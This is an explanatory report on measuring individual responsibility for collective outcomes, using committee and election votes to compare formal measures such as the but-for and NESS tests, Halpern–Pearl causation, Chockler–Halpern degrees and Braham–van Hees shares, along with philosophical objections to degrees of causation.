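# Measuring individual responsibility for collective outcomes: forward-looking and backward-looking degrees

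## Forward and backward responsibility: the two questions and the terms needed

Responsibility for collective outcomes is a topic in ethics, game theory and computer science. It concerns what each person has to answer for when many people together bring about an outcome, such as a warmer climate, an overgrazed pasture or a bad committee decision. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a yes-or-no question. More recently, researchers have also tried to measure how responsible each person is by assigning a number, usually between 0 and 1. Voting is a convenient test case because the rules are exact and anyone can count what each person did.

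Suppose a committee of five chooses between two options by simple majority, with no abstentions. Option U is harmful (for example, it lets a factory empty its waste into a river), and option A is acceptable. Four members vote for U, one votes for A, and U wins.

Before the vote, all five members had the same power to stop U, including the one who went on to dissent, because each had one vote. No member could guarantee that U would lose, since three of the others might vote for it. But a member could stop U by voting against it if the other four split two against two, which happens in six of the 16 ways those four can vote.

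Now that U has won, we can ask what each member contributed to the result. The dissenter seems to have contributed nothing. The other four voted for the harm that resulted, but if any one of them had switched to A, U would still have won, 3 to 2. A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the result, so none of the four was pivotal. Two of them would have had to switch for A to win.

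The two questions can therefore have different answers for the same person. The dissenter had as much power as anyone else to stop U but no visible share in bringing it about. The reverse can also happen. If only guaranteed prevention counts, none of the five could prevent U, yet one may still want to say that four of them contributed to it. If only pivotal votes count as contributions, no member contributed to the harm the committee did, which is hard to believe. Depending on the published measure used, a supporter of U in this vote has a degree of responsibility anywhere from 0 to 1.

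### Obligation, ability and contribution

Everyday language does not separate the two questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "What is a person responsible for?" may be about who was at fault or about someone's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child.

Formal work has taken up the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's version of the distinction. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. It differs from backward-looking responsibility in the standpoint of the person judging. One judges forward-looking responsibility as if the outcome were still open, and backward-looking responsibility as if it had already happened. Either kind can therefore concern the past or the future. Asking today who would be to blame if a dam burst next year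 is a backward-looking question about the future. Asking, years after a committee met, what its members had an obligation to prevent on the morning of the vote is a forward-looking question about the past.

The formal measures define forward responsibility as the degree to which an agent or group is *able* to prevent an outcome before it is settled, which is narrower than an obligation to prevent it. Backward responsibility is the degree to which the actions of an agent or group contributed to an outcome that has occurred. Moving from ability to obligation requires a further premise, which *Measures of individual and groupwise ex-post and ex-ante responsibility* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2019) includes in its working definition: given that an outcome is undesirable, the more influence an agent could exert to prevent it, the more responsibility the agent has to help prevent it.

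That premise is plausible, but capacity is only one of the usual reasons for asking a particular person to act. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* also lists moral responsibility for the problem, causal contribution to it and ties of community. The obligation doesn't require complete control either. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a public transport company's director, who is responsible for the passengers' safety. The director must hire qualified drivers and have the vehicles inspected, which should keep passengers safe in normal circumstances. A director who does this has done everything the responsibility requires, even if a storm or a terrorist attack kills some passengers.

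The two kinds of responsibility also connect, because one way of doing wrong is to neglect a forward-looking responsibility, and another is to breach a duty. In *The Food Warden*, a duty prescribes an action and a responsibility prescribes an outcome. "Vote against U" is therefore a duty, and "see to it that the committee does not adopt U" is a responsibility. The dissenter fulfilled the duty, but whether they also met the responsibility depends on what else they could have done, such as persuading two colleagues the week before.

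The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses "forward-looking" differently from this report, for theories that justify the practice of praise and blame by its good effects on later behaviour.

### Cause, blame and liability

Causing something is different from being morally responsible for it. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch has clearly caused it, but their moral responsibility is in doubt if they had no reason to expect the explosion.

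Backward-looking moral responsibility itself comes in several varieties, of which van de Poel and Sand discuss three:

- A person is *blameworthy* for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame them for it. This requires some control over what happened.
- A person is *accountable* if they owe others an explanation. For this a reasonable suspicion of control is enough. Someone who suddenly slaps a companion in the face owes an account of it, even if the account turns out to be a seizure and removes the blame.
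- A person is *liable* if they have an obligation to put things right, by compensation or repair. Philosophers disagree about whether this presupposes blame. Some hold that having caused the damage can be enough.

If the committee votes by secret ballot, people living downstream may reasonably ask all five members to explain themselves. The dissenter is then accountable, but has a good answer. Statutes and courts determine legal liability separately, under rules that sometimes make people pay for damage that nobody blames them for.

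Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses the distinctions to identify common sources of dispute. Such a dispute could easily start over the committee. One person says the four supporters are "responsible", meaning that they should pay for the clean-up, and another denies it, meaning that no single vote made a difference. The two haven't yet disagreed, because they are using "responsible" in different senses.

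### Three conditions for moral responsibility

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt three conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome, which they regard as canonical: the person's conduct resulted from an autonomous choice, the conduct was a causal factor for the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar use nearly the same conditions, which they call agency, causal relevance and the possibility to act otherwise.

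A case from Braham and van Hees shows why the list needs its third item. A carjacker threatens to kill a driver, the driver hands over the car, and the carjacker uses it in a bank robbery in which bystanders are hurt. The driver chose autonomously in their thin sense, since giving in to a threat is a sensible way to pursue one's own interests, and the car played a part in the robbery. But the driver had no alternative that anyone could reasonably demand.

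Philosophers dispute this third condition. In a famous example by Harry Frankfurt, Jones is considering some action, and Black, who wants Jones to perform it, stands ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation at the first sign of reluctance. Jones goes ahead unprompted and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, and seems responsible all the same. (Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism or leaves Jones some alternative after all.)

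For voting, a more ordinary version of the worry matters more. A supporter of U in the 4–1 vote could have voted differently, but given the other ballots, this would not have changed the result. Braham and van Hees think this can still count as an opportunity to do otherwise. They imagine two snipers who both fire at a victim, where the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim but could have avoided being a cause of the death, and for them that is the opportunity that counts. If responsibility instead requires an opportunity to change the *outcome*, the first sniper is not responsible, and probably neither are the four committee members.

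The numerical measures cover only part of the three conditions, so a high value does not by itself establish blame. The measures presuppose agency, an assumption Baier and colleagues state explicitly. Most of the backward measures are designed to quantify causal relevance. The measures represent the opportunity to do otherwise only as the existence of another option and what would have followed from it, and they mostly leave out whether one could *reasonably* demand that option. A member who voted for U because an employer threatened dismissal gets the same value as one who voted for it willingly. Someone also has to mark U as undesirable before any calculation starts.

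### Decision trees

Many of these measures need a precise record of who could do what, when, and with what knowledge. This record is usually a decision tree, which game theorists call an extensive-form game. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) uses a version of it. An example with a two-person committee is enough to explain this version.

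Ann and Ben each vote for U or A without seeing the other's ballot. If they agree, their choice wins; otherwise, a coin toss decides. The decision tree starts with a decision point for Ann, with one branch for U and one for A. Each branch leads to a decision point for Ben with the same two options, making four paths in total. The two paths on which they agree end in the option they both chose. The other two each lead to a chance event that results in U or A with probability one half each.

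The tree shows Ann voting first, but Ben votes without knowing what Ann did. Ben's two decision points therefore form an *information set*, a set of points that the agent choosing there cannot tell apart. Trees represent simultaneous votes this way, because the order shown doesn't matter if the later voter doesn't know the earlier vote.

A *strategy* specifies what an agent will do at every decision point they may reach, and the act must be the same throughout an information set. Ben has two strategies, voting for U and voting for A. If he could see Ann's ballot, he would have four, because he could also choose to copy her vote or oppose it. A group's strategies combine those of its members.

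The coin could be replaced with a tie-break rule in an old statute book that nobody can find. The rule favours either U or A, but neither voter has any justified way of saying how likely each is. This is *ambiguity*, whereas the coin involves probabilistic risk. A *scenario* is one complete way in which everything outside a person's or group's control might turn out, leaving aside chance events with known probabilities. Ben faces two scenarios with the coin, one for each way Ann may vote, and four with the lost rule.

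| Ann's vote | How a tie is broken | Probability of U if Ben votes U | Probability of U if Ben votes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | coin | 1 | 1/2 |
| A | coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| U | rule favours U | 1 | 1 |
| A | rule favours U | 1 | 0 |
| U | rule favours A | 1 | 0 |
| A | rule favours A | 0 | 0 |

With the coin, Ben's vote shifts the probability of U by one half whatever Ann does, but with the lost rule, his vote determines whether U occurs in two scenarios and has no effect in the other two. Much of the disagreement between measures of forward responsibility is about whether to take the largest difference across such scenarios or consider only what Ben can guarantee.

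Neither Ann's vote nor the lost rule has a probability in the table. Heitzig and Hiller insist on this for Ann's vote because people choose freely. They argue that a belief about how others will act may explain how responsible somebody feels, but it cannot justify a lower degree of responsibility. Their 2019 slides use the example of a firing squad of *N* soldiers in which any one bullet kills. If a soldier may assume that each of the others fires with probability *p*, the soldier's own choice matters only if all the others hold their fire, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). With ten others and *p* = 1/2, this is about one in a thousand, and every soldier in the squad could use the same calculation to claim little responsibility.

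Braham and van Hees are more permissive. They consider only feasible combinations of other people's actions, roughly those that one could expect from rational people with their preferences. Both positions have problems. If three committee members have announced for weeks that they will vote for U, it is odd to treat their votes as completely unknown. But if such forecasts count as an excuse, everybody in a large enough group can be excused.

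The choice of tree matters as much as the choice of formula. In a model that begins with the vote, the dissenter bears no responsibility. Braham and van Hees point out that the dissenter may bear some in a model that begins earlier, for example if the vote could not have taken place had that member refused to join the committee. They see no neutral way of deciding where the model should start, though some choices are better justified than others.

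### What a number is for

One reason to measure responsibility by degree, rather than with a yes or no, is to divide compensation. If the committee members must pay for cleaning the river, their shares have to add up to the whole bill. Shares of blame need not add up in this way. Heitzig and Hiller remark that when two people shoot a third at the same moment, each is, according to some intuitions, more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would be. A measure that suits compensation may therefore be a poor measure of blame.

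Forward degrees are used to decide who should act first or take most care. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) describes a practical use for backward degrees too. After a failure in a system of several AI agents, such as a network of traffic-light controllers, a designer with limited resources can start by correcting the agents with the highest degrees.

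A measure of responsibility would also help people design voting rules. Braham and van Hees report the philosopher Philip Pettit's worry that if a group can do harm for which none of its members is responsible, the members have an incentive to organise themselves that way. With a measure, a designer could check beforehand whether a proposed rule allows such harm.

All these uses need a normative measure, one that states how people *should* ascribe responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller say they offer one, and they set aside how people in fact judge, which psychologists study by experiment. (When Baier and colleagues call their own approach "descriptive", they mean that it leaves out values and intentions.) A survey in which most people excused the four supporters of U would not refute a normative measure that held each of them fully responsible. But the two questions are not fully separate. Heitzig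 and Hiller test their formulas against small cases, such as someone who fires at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded, and they want a formula to give the answer that somebody judges to be right.

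## How much a vote contributed to the outcome

U won the committee's vote by 4 to 1. We have to know which votes caused that result before we can ask how much each supporter contributed to it. Lawyers and philosophers have yes-or-no tests for causation, but the tests disagree whenever a majority is larger than necessary.

### Which votes were causes

Under the *but-for test*, the standard test in law, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes passes the test. When a candidate wins 11–0, no vote passes, because the candidate would still have won without any single one of them. The test then implies that no individual vote caused the victory, even though the votes alone produced it.

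Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate the same problem with a rescue. Three people find an injured jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two could lift the trunk, but all three do. If any one of them had stood aside, the jogger would still have got out, so by the but-for test no one's lifting caused the rescue.

A better test is the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated in 1959 and Richard Wright later developed. An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without the act. In the woods, each of the three pairs of walkers is such a set. Each walker belongs to two of them, so all three walkers are causes. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are such a set. There are 462 of these sets, and each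 vote belongs to 252 of them, so all eleven votes are causes under this test, while none is under the but-for test. In the 6–5 election, the only such set is the six winning votes, so the five losing votes are not causes.

A stricter version of the test requires every element of the set to be necessary, not just the act in question. The two versions identify the same acts as causes but yield different numbers of sets, which matters for measures that count them.

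The NESS test has trouble with a different kind of case, which philosophers call *pre-emption*, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. If we apply the NESS test to the two throws alone, both qualify as causes because each was sufficient to break the bottle, even though only Suzy's did.

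### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 meant to deal with both problems. It starts from a *causal model*, a list of variables with an equation for each showing how its value depends on the others. For the bottle, the model has five variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each of their rocks hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

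As Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate the definition, an act caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. One can divide the variables into two groups, one containing the act and the steps by which it leads to the outcome and the other containing the rest, and then set the rest to some values, possibly different from their actual ones, so that:
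   - (a) without the act, the outcome does not occur;
   - (b) with the act, the outcome occurs, and it still occurs if one resets any of the variables in the act's own group to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "throwing a rock and sneezing" could be a cause.)

Condition 2(a) is the but-for test, except that one may apply it in an imagined situation. If we imagine that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters with Suzy's throw and survives without it, so her throw is a cause. If we instead imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives without Billy's throw, so his throw passes 2(a). But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value in this imagined situation, the bottle survives even though he throws, so his throw fails 2(b).

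If five voters in the 11–0 election had chosen the losing candidate instead, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. Any voter could be among those six, so all eleven votes are causes, as under the NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, explained this agreement by giving conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet these conditions.

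The freedom to imagine other people acting differently also produces odd results. Suppose Ann loads Ben's gun, but Ben never fires it, and a prisoner dies because Carl shoots him. Under the 2001 definition, Ann's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if Ben had fired and Carl had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened condition 2(b) in 2005 to exclude this case.

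Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a voting example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood that remained a problem after the repair. Smith beats Jones by 17–2. The 17 votes for Smith are causes of Smith's victory and the two votes for Jones are not, as one would expect. But if there is a third candidate, Lee, for whom nobody votes, the two votes for Jones also become causes of Smith's victory. This is because, if eight of Smith's supporters had chosen Lee, Smith would lead Lee by 9–8, and one of Jones's supporters could then create a tie by moving to Lee.

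Halpern's revision lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values when we ask what would have happened without the act. Suzy's throw is still a cause of the bottle breaking. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without her throw. Condition 2(b) becomes unnecessary because it only guarded against non-actual values. Jones's two supporters are no longer causes of Smith's victory.

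Under the new definition, no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause any longer, because changing one vote while the others stay the same doesn't change the result. Any group of six votes is a cause, and each vote is only *part of a cause*. Halpern accepts this, and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the new definition. An advantage is that the definition now distinguishes an 11–0 victory from a 6–5 victory, in which each winning vote is a cause in its own right. But "cause" and "part of a cause" still form a very coarse scale for comparing the two.

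### Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame

Hana Chockler and Halpern had proposed a finer scale eleven years earlier, using the 2001 definition. They thought that someone who votes for the winner in an 11–0 election is less responsible for the victory than someone who does so in a 6–5 election. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

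In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already pivotal, so *k* = 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five others must change sides before any given vote is pivotal, so each of the eleven voters has degree 1/6. If the result is 1001–0, 500 others must change sides, so each voter's degree is 1/501. In the committee's 4–1 vote for U, one other supporter would have to defect, so each supporter has degree 1/2. The dissenter has degree 0.

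The degree of responsibility measures how far the actual situation was from one in which the act decided the outcome. Chockler and Halpern also used it to check computer systems, where a component has degree 1 if its failure alone breaks the system, and a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures. The formula doesn't represent intentions or what else the agent could have done, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Braham and van Hees regard it as a measure of causation under another name.

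What the agent knew enters through a second measure, the *degree of blame*. List the situations the agent considered possible before acting, with a probability for each. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have degree 0. If each marksman thinks the ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

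A version of the rock-throwing story shows the averaging at work. Before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 |
| Both rocks will hit at the same moment | 1/2 |
| Her rock will hit before Billy's | 1 |
| Billy will not throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is the average of the four, 5/8.

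The same calculation works for a secret ballot. A committee member votes for U and thinks each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way. The others split evenly with probability 6/16, which makes the member's vote pivotal (degree 1). Three of them also vote for U with probability 4/16 (degree 1/2), and all four do with probability 1/16 (degree 1/3). Otherwise U loses and the degree is 0. The degree of blame is therefore 6/16 + 2/16 + 1/48 = 25/48, slightly more than one half.

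But a member who voted for U firmly believing it would lose has a degree of blame of 0, even if U then won by one vote. Heitzig and Hiller reject this kind of excuse when they refuse to assign probabilities to other people's choices. Chockler and Halpern have a partial answer. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known of the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide which set is right.

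### Braham and van Hees's shares

Braham and van Hees were after something different. They wanted to know what share of the total causal contribution each person made, so that the values for everyone involved add up to 1. They start from the observation that being a cause under the NESS test has no magnitude, since an act either was a necessary element of a given sufficient set or it wasn't. But the same act can be necessary in many sufficient sets, and one can count them. Their measure for person *i* is

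*β*(*i*) = *C*(*i*) / (sum of *C*(*j*) over everyone involved),

where *C*(*i*) is the number of sufficient sets of actual acts that would stop being sufficient without *i*'s act. Each of the three walkers is necessary in two such sets, so each made 2/6, or one third, of the contribution to the rescue. In a 6–5 election each winning vote gets 1/6, and in an 11–0 election each gets 1/11. The four supporters of U get 1/4 each.

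For a simple majority vote, this measure is just 1 divided by the number of people on the winning side. It becomes more interesting when members have different roles. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five in which a proposal passes if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. Member 1's vote is necessary in 11 sufficient sets: member 1 alone, with any one of the others, or with any two. Each of the other four members' votes is necessary in three. The counts total 23, so member 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

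They use the example to explain why they don't count only *minimal* sets, in which every element is necessary. Member 1 belongs to one minimal set, which contains nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three. Counting only minimal sets would therefore give member 1 1/13 and the others 3/13 each. That can't be right, because member 1 could do alone what the others could do only in threes.

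Both ways of counting come from the study of voting power. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures a member's power as the number of winning coalitions the member can turn into losing ones, divided by the total for all members. Braham and van Hees prove that *β* is this same index for a smaller game, whose players are the acts that people actually performed. Counting minimal sets corresponds to an index by Manfred Holler. Braham and van Hees don't use a measure based on the Shapley value because they see no justification for one of its axioms when applied to single events. Their proof makes the link between forward and backward responsibility exact. A power index is calculated from every way the members might vote, and the causal measure from only the votes they cast, so the dissenter in the 4–1 vote has as much power as anyone but a causal share of 0.

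A person can also have a share of the causal contribution to an outcome without having any power over it. Suppose one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin into a river, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. Braham and van Hees divide the toxin into five half-litre portions and treat each as a separate act. Any two portions are enough to kill the fish, so all five count equally, and the firms' shares are 4/5 and 1/5. The second firm has a share even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them. Braham and van Hees conclude that being unable to prevent a harm does not excuse those who contributed to it.

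### Objections to the two measures

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. In a 6–5 election, the six winning votes have degree 1 each, for a total of 6. In an 11–0 election, the eleven votes have degree 1/6 each, for a total of 11/6, or about 1.8. The total for a bare majority always equals the number of people in it, while the total for a unanimous vote stays below 2 in an electorate of any odd size. If each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election had to pay a fraction of the damage equal to their degree, together they would pay for it six times over. This is not a defect in a measure of blame, since blame need not add up, but the degrees must then be interpreted as something other than shares, most obviously as distance from being pivotal.

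Braham and van Hees's shares add up to a fixed total, so they fall whenever somebody else joins in. Chockler and Halpern's degrees also fall. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, think that no measure of causal contribution should have this property if it is to guide judgements of responsibility. In their example, two companies each dump enough chemicals into a river to kill a species of fish. If a third company does the same, it is hard to see why the first should become less responsible, since it has done exactly what it did before. They also cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that it would otherwise be easy to escape responsibility by inviting a few more friends to participate.

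This contradicts the intuition that Chockler and Halpern began with. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs explain that intuition away by arguing that when many people do the same thing, it comes to seem normal and refusing becomes harder, which may excuse each of them a little. The excuse comes from the social situation, not from the number of causes. This explanation is plausible for companies that can watch each other, but less so for a secret ballot, where no one knew that the others would vote the same way. Anyone who thinks that a voter in an 11–0 majority is less responsible there than one in a 6–5 majority must have some other reason.

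A separate difficulty is that the values depend on which variables the model contains. In a model with only two throws and a bottle, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw would be pivotal only if Billy didn't throw. In a model that also includes whose rock hits, her degree is 1, because holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value makes her throw pivotal without any changes.

The same thing can happen in a committee. Suppose the chair counts the hands raised for U one at a time and declares U adopted at the third. If the model contains only the votes and the result, the four supporters have degree 1/2 each. If it also records which hands the chair counted, the three supporters who were counted have degree 1 and the fourth has degree 0, although the votes and the voting rule are the same in both models. Halpern defends this sensitivity on the ground that including the mechanism in a model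 shows that one cares about it. That may be so, but few people would let a member's blame depend on where the chair happened to start counting.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, whether something is a cause can depend even on the range of values another variable can take. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, B is not a cause, because its waste could not have changed the outcome in either case, but B is a cause if A could also have dumped 50.

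Adding Lee to the ballot has an even stranger effect on Chockler and Halpern's numbers, making Jones's two supporters almost as responsible for Smith's victory as Smith's 17 supporters. Each Smith supporter has degree 1/8, because seven others would have to switch to Jones to make that vote pivotal. Each Jones supporter now has degree 1/9, because eight changes are enough to make that vote pivotal.

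The formula also depends only on the smallest number of changes that would make an act pivotal. In the committee where member 1 can pass a proposal alone, member 1's vote becomes pivotal if two of the other four members switch their votes. Any other member's vote becomes pivotal if member 1 and one of the remaining three switch theirs. Each case takes two changes, so all five members have degree 1/3. Braham and van Hees's measure gives member 1 almost four times as much as anyone else, because it counts all the sufficient sets in which a vote is necessary.

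The measures can differ on whether a vote contributed at all. In another committee from Braham and van Hees, five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The first three members vote for it. The first two have 55 votes between them, and adding the third member's 15 to either one's votes alone would not reach 51, so the third member's share is 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the third member 1/3, since the vote would have been pivotal if the second member had voted against and the fourth in favour. (Under the 2005 definition it would be 0.) Braham and van Hees think that the third member may still be to blame, because only luck kept the vote from counting. Whether people can be to blame for votes that changed nothing is a moral question, which can't be answered with either formula.

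### Does causation come in degrees?

The two measures give such different results that they may not measure the same thing. In *'More of a Cause'*, Kaiserman (2018) surveyed the work on degrees of causation and found that the title phrase has several meanings. It can mean that one event made a bigger difference than another, or came closer to making one. It can also mean that the event played a part in more separate "causings" of the effect, or a larger part in each of them. Chockler and Halpern's degree measures how close an act came to making a difference, while Braham and van Hees's share depends on how many causings an act took part in. Kaiserman thinks that none of these measures is better than the others except for a particular purpose.

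Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, had already proposed his own measure. In his view, causation has no degrees, but several causes can contribute to the same effect to different degrees. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, explain this with the novel *Good Omens*, which Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored it more than Gaiman, but Pratchett may have contributed more of the ideas.

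One way to measure contribution is to take a minimal set of events that were jointly sufficient for the effect and find how probable the effect would have been given each event alone, with background conditions held fixed. An event's degree of contribution is the probability of the effect given that event, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all events in the set. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness alone and 0.2 given the rain alone, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

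In a 6–5 election there is one causing with six members, and if the voters are alike, each member contributed 1/6 to it. In an 11–0 election there are 462 causings, and each vote contributed 1/6 to each of the 252 it took part in. Additional supporters therefore do not reduce anyone's contribution to a given causing. But each voter in the 11–0 election has 252 separate contributions, and it is not obvious how to combine them into one number.

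The probabilities also depend on much more than the vote. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine a cabinet that votes for an unjust war, in which one minister is so influential that the others tend to follow. That minister's vote contributed more than the others' votes did, although all the votes counted equally. They accept that a contribution depends heavily on circumstances outside the act. This is reasonable for causes, but, as they admit, it makes the size of a contribution very hard to work out in practice.

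Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* presents a puzzle about how to compare contributions. Two assassins, unaware of each other, each shoot the same victim, who dies. In one version, a single bullet is enough to kill. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. One can argue that each assassin contributed more in the first version, because each shot was sufficient, or in the second, because each shot was necessary. The same puzzle arises when two committee members both vote for U, and we compare a case where U needs one vote with a case where it needs two.

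The measures fall into three groups on how much a vote contributed to the outcome. The table's values for contributions to a causing apply to cases where the voters or assassins are alike.

| Case | 1/(*k* + 1) | Share *β* | Contribution to each causing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 election, each winning vote | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 election, each vote | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 4–1 committee vote, each supporter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
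| Two shots, one is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two shots, both necessary | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, concludes that there are no degrees of causal contribution to measure. She is arguing against the view, in the ethics of war, that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. As Beebee and Kaiserman summarise her argument, a greater contribution could be one that is closer to necessary for the outcome or one that is closer to sufficient. These two ideas sometimes give opposite answers, and nothing settles which is right, so the notion of a degree of causation is an illusion.

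Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reply that clearer cases can settle the question. If it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish, and one company dumps nine while another dumps one, both contributions are necessary, yet the first company seems more responsible. A measure of closeness to necessity, such as Chockler and Halpern's, gives both companies a score of 1. Closeness to sufficiency ranks them correctly and also avoids dilution, so Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs adopt it and conclude that the assassins contribute more when one bullet is enough. For votes of equal weight, however, this criterion ignores the margin. A vote in an 11-member election needs five others to be sufficient whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0, so someone who thinks the margin matters needs a different measure.

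Beebee and Kaiserman reply to Sartorio that a concept can have two conflicting measures and still be coherent. Responsibility may have more than one causal dimension, in which case some questions about who is more responsible have no answer.

Helen Beebee has since joined the sceptics. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use their own article, *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, as an example. Suppose one author had the idea without which there would have been no paper, another put in most of the hours on the references, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. Calling one of them *the* degree of causation adds no information and wrongly suggests that the others matter less.

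Baron and colleagues also argue that degrees of causation are unnecessary. Suppose a theorist holds that one person is more responsible because that person was more of a cause, and was more of a cause because the act was closer to being necessary for the outcome. The theorist could skip the middle step and base responsibility directly on closeness to necessity. The arithmetic for voting would stay the same, since five people would still have had to switch before a vote in an 11–0 majority became pivotal. Baron and colleagues would only object to calling the result an amount of causation.

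In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend the idea that token causality comes in degrees. They see no reason why degrees would need a single correct measure to exist and be useful. Scientists often have to decide which of an event's dozens of causes deserve attention. In experiments, people also make graded causal judgements consistently, and in team tasks a model derived from Chockler and Halpern's formula closely predicts those judgements.

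Illari and colleagues, however, agree with the sceptics that degrees of causality cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. If they are right, someone who wants to use 1/2 or 1/4 to assign blame needs to show more than that the number correctly describes how a supporter's vote was connected to the adoption of U. They also need an ethical argument that blame should follow distance from being pivotal, or the count of sufficient sets.

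## Whether a vote that changed nothing can count as a contribution to harm

Each of the four members who voted for U can say that U would have won without them, and each is right. As a defence, this amounts to a short argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if their act made a difference to it.
2. When an option wins by more votes than it needed, no single vote made a difference.
3. So no voter is responsible for the harm.

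The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to hold the four responsible must reject a premise. They can deny that responsibility requires making a difference, or argue that a vote makes a difference in some less obvious sense.

Philosophers mostly discuss a forward-looking version of the argument, which Gunnemyr (2021) calls the inefficacy argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. On this version, because one act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to refrain from the act. The two versions need separate answers because a member may have had a good reason to vote against U even if their vote for it turned out to contribute nothing.

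The argument is awkward even for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that we want to condemn acts like these because of what happens when enough people do them, but no single act seems to have a bad result.

### Parfit on what people do together

Two gunmen shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did. If only the effects of single acts matter, neither did anything wrong. Parfit (1984) calls this conclusion absurd in *Reasons and Persons* and proposes that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

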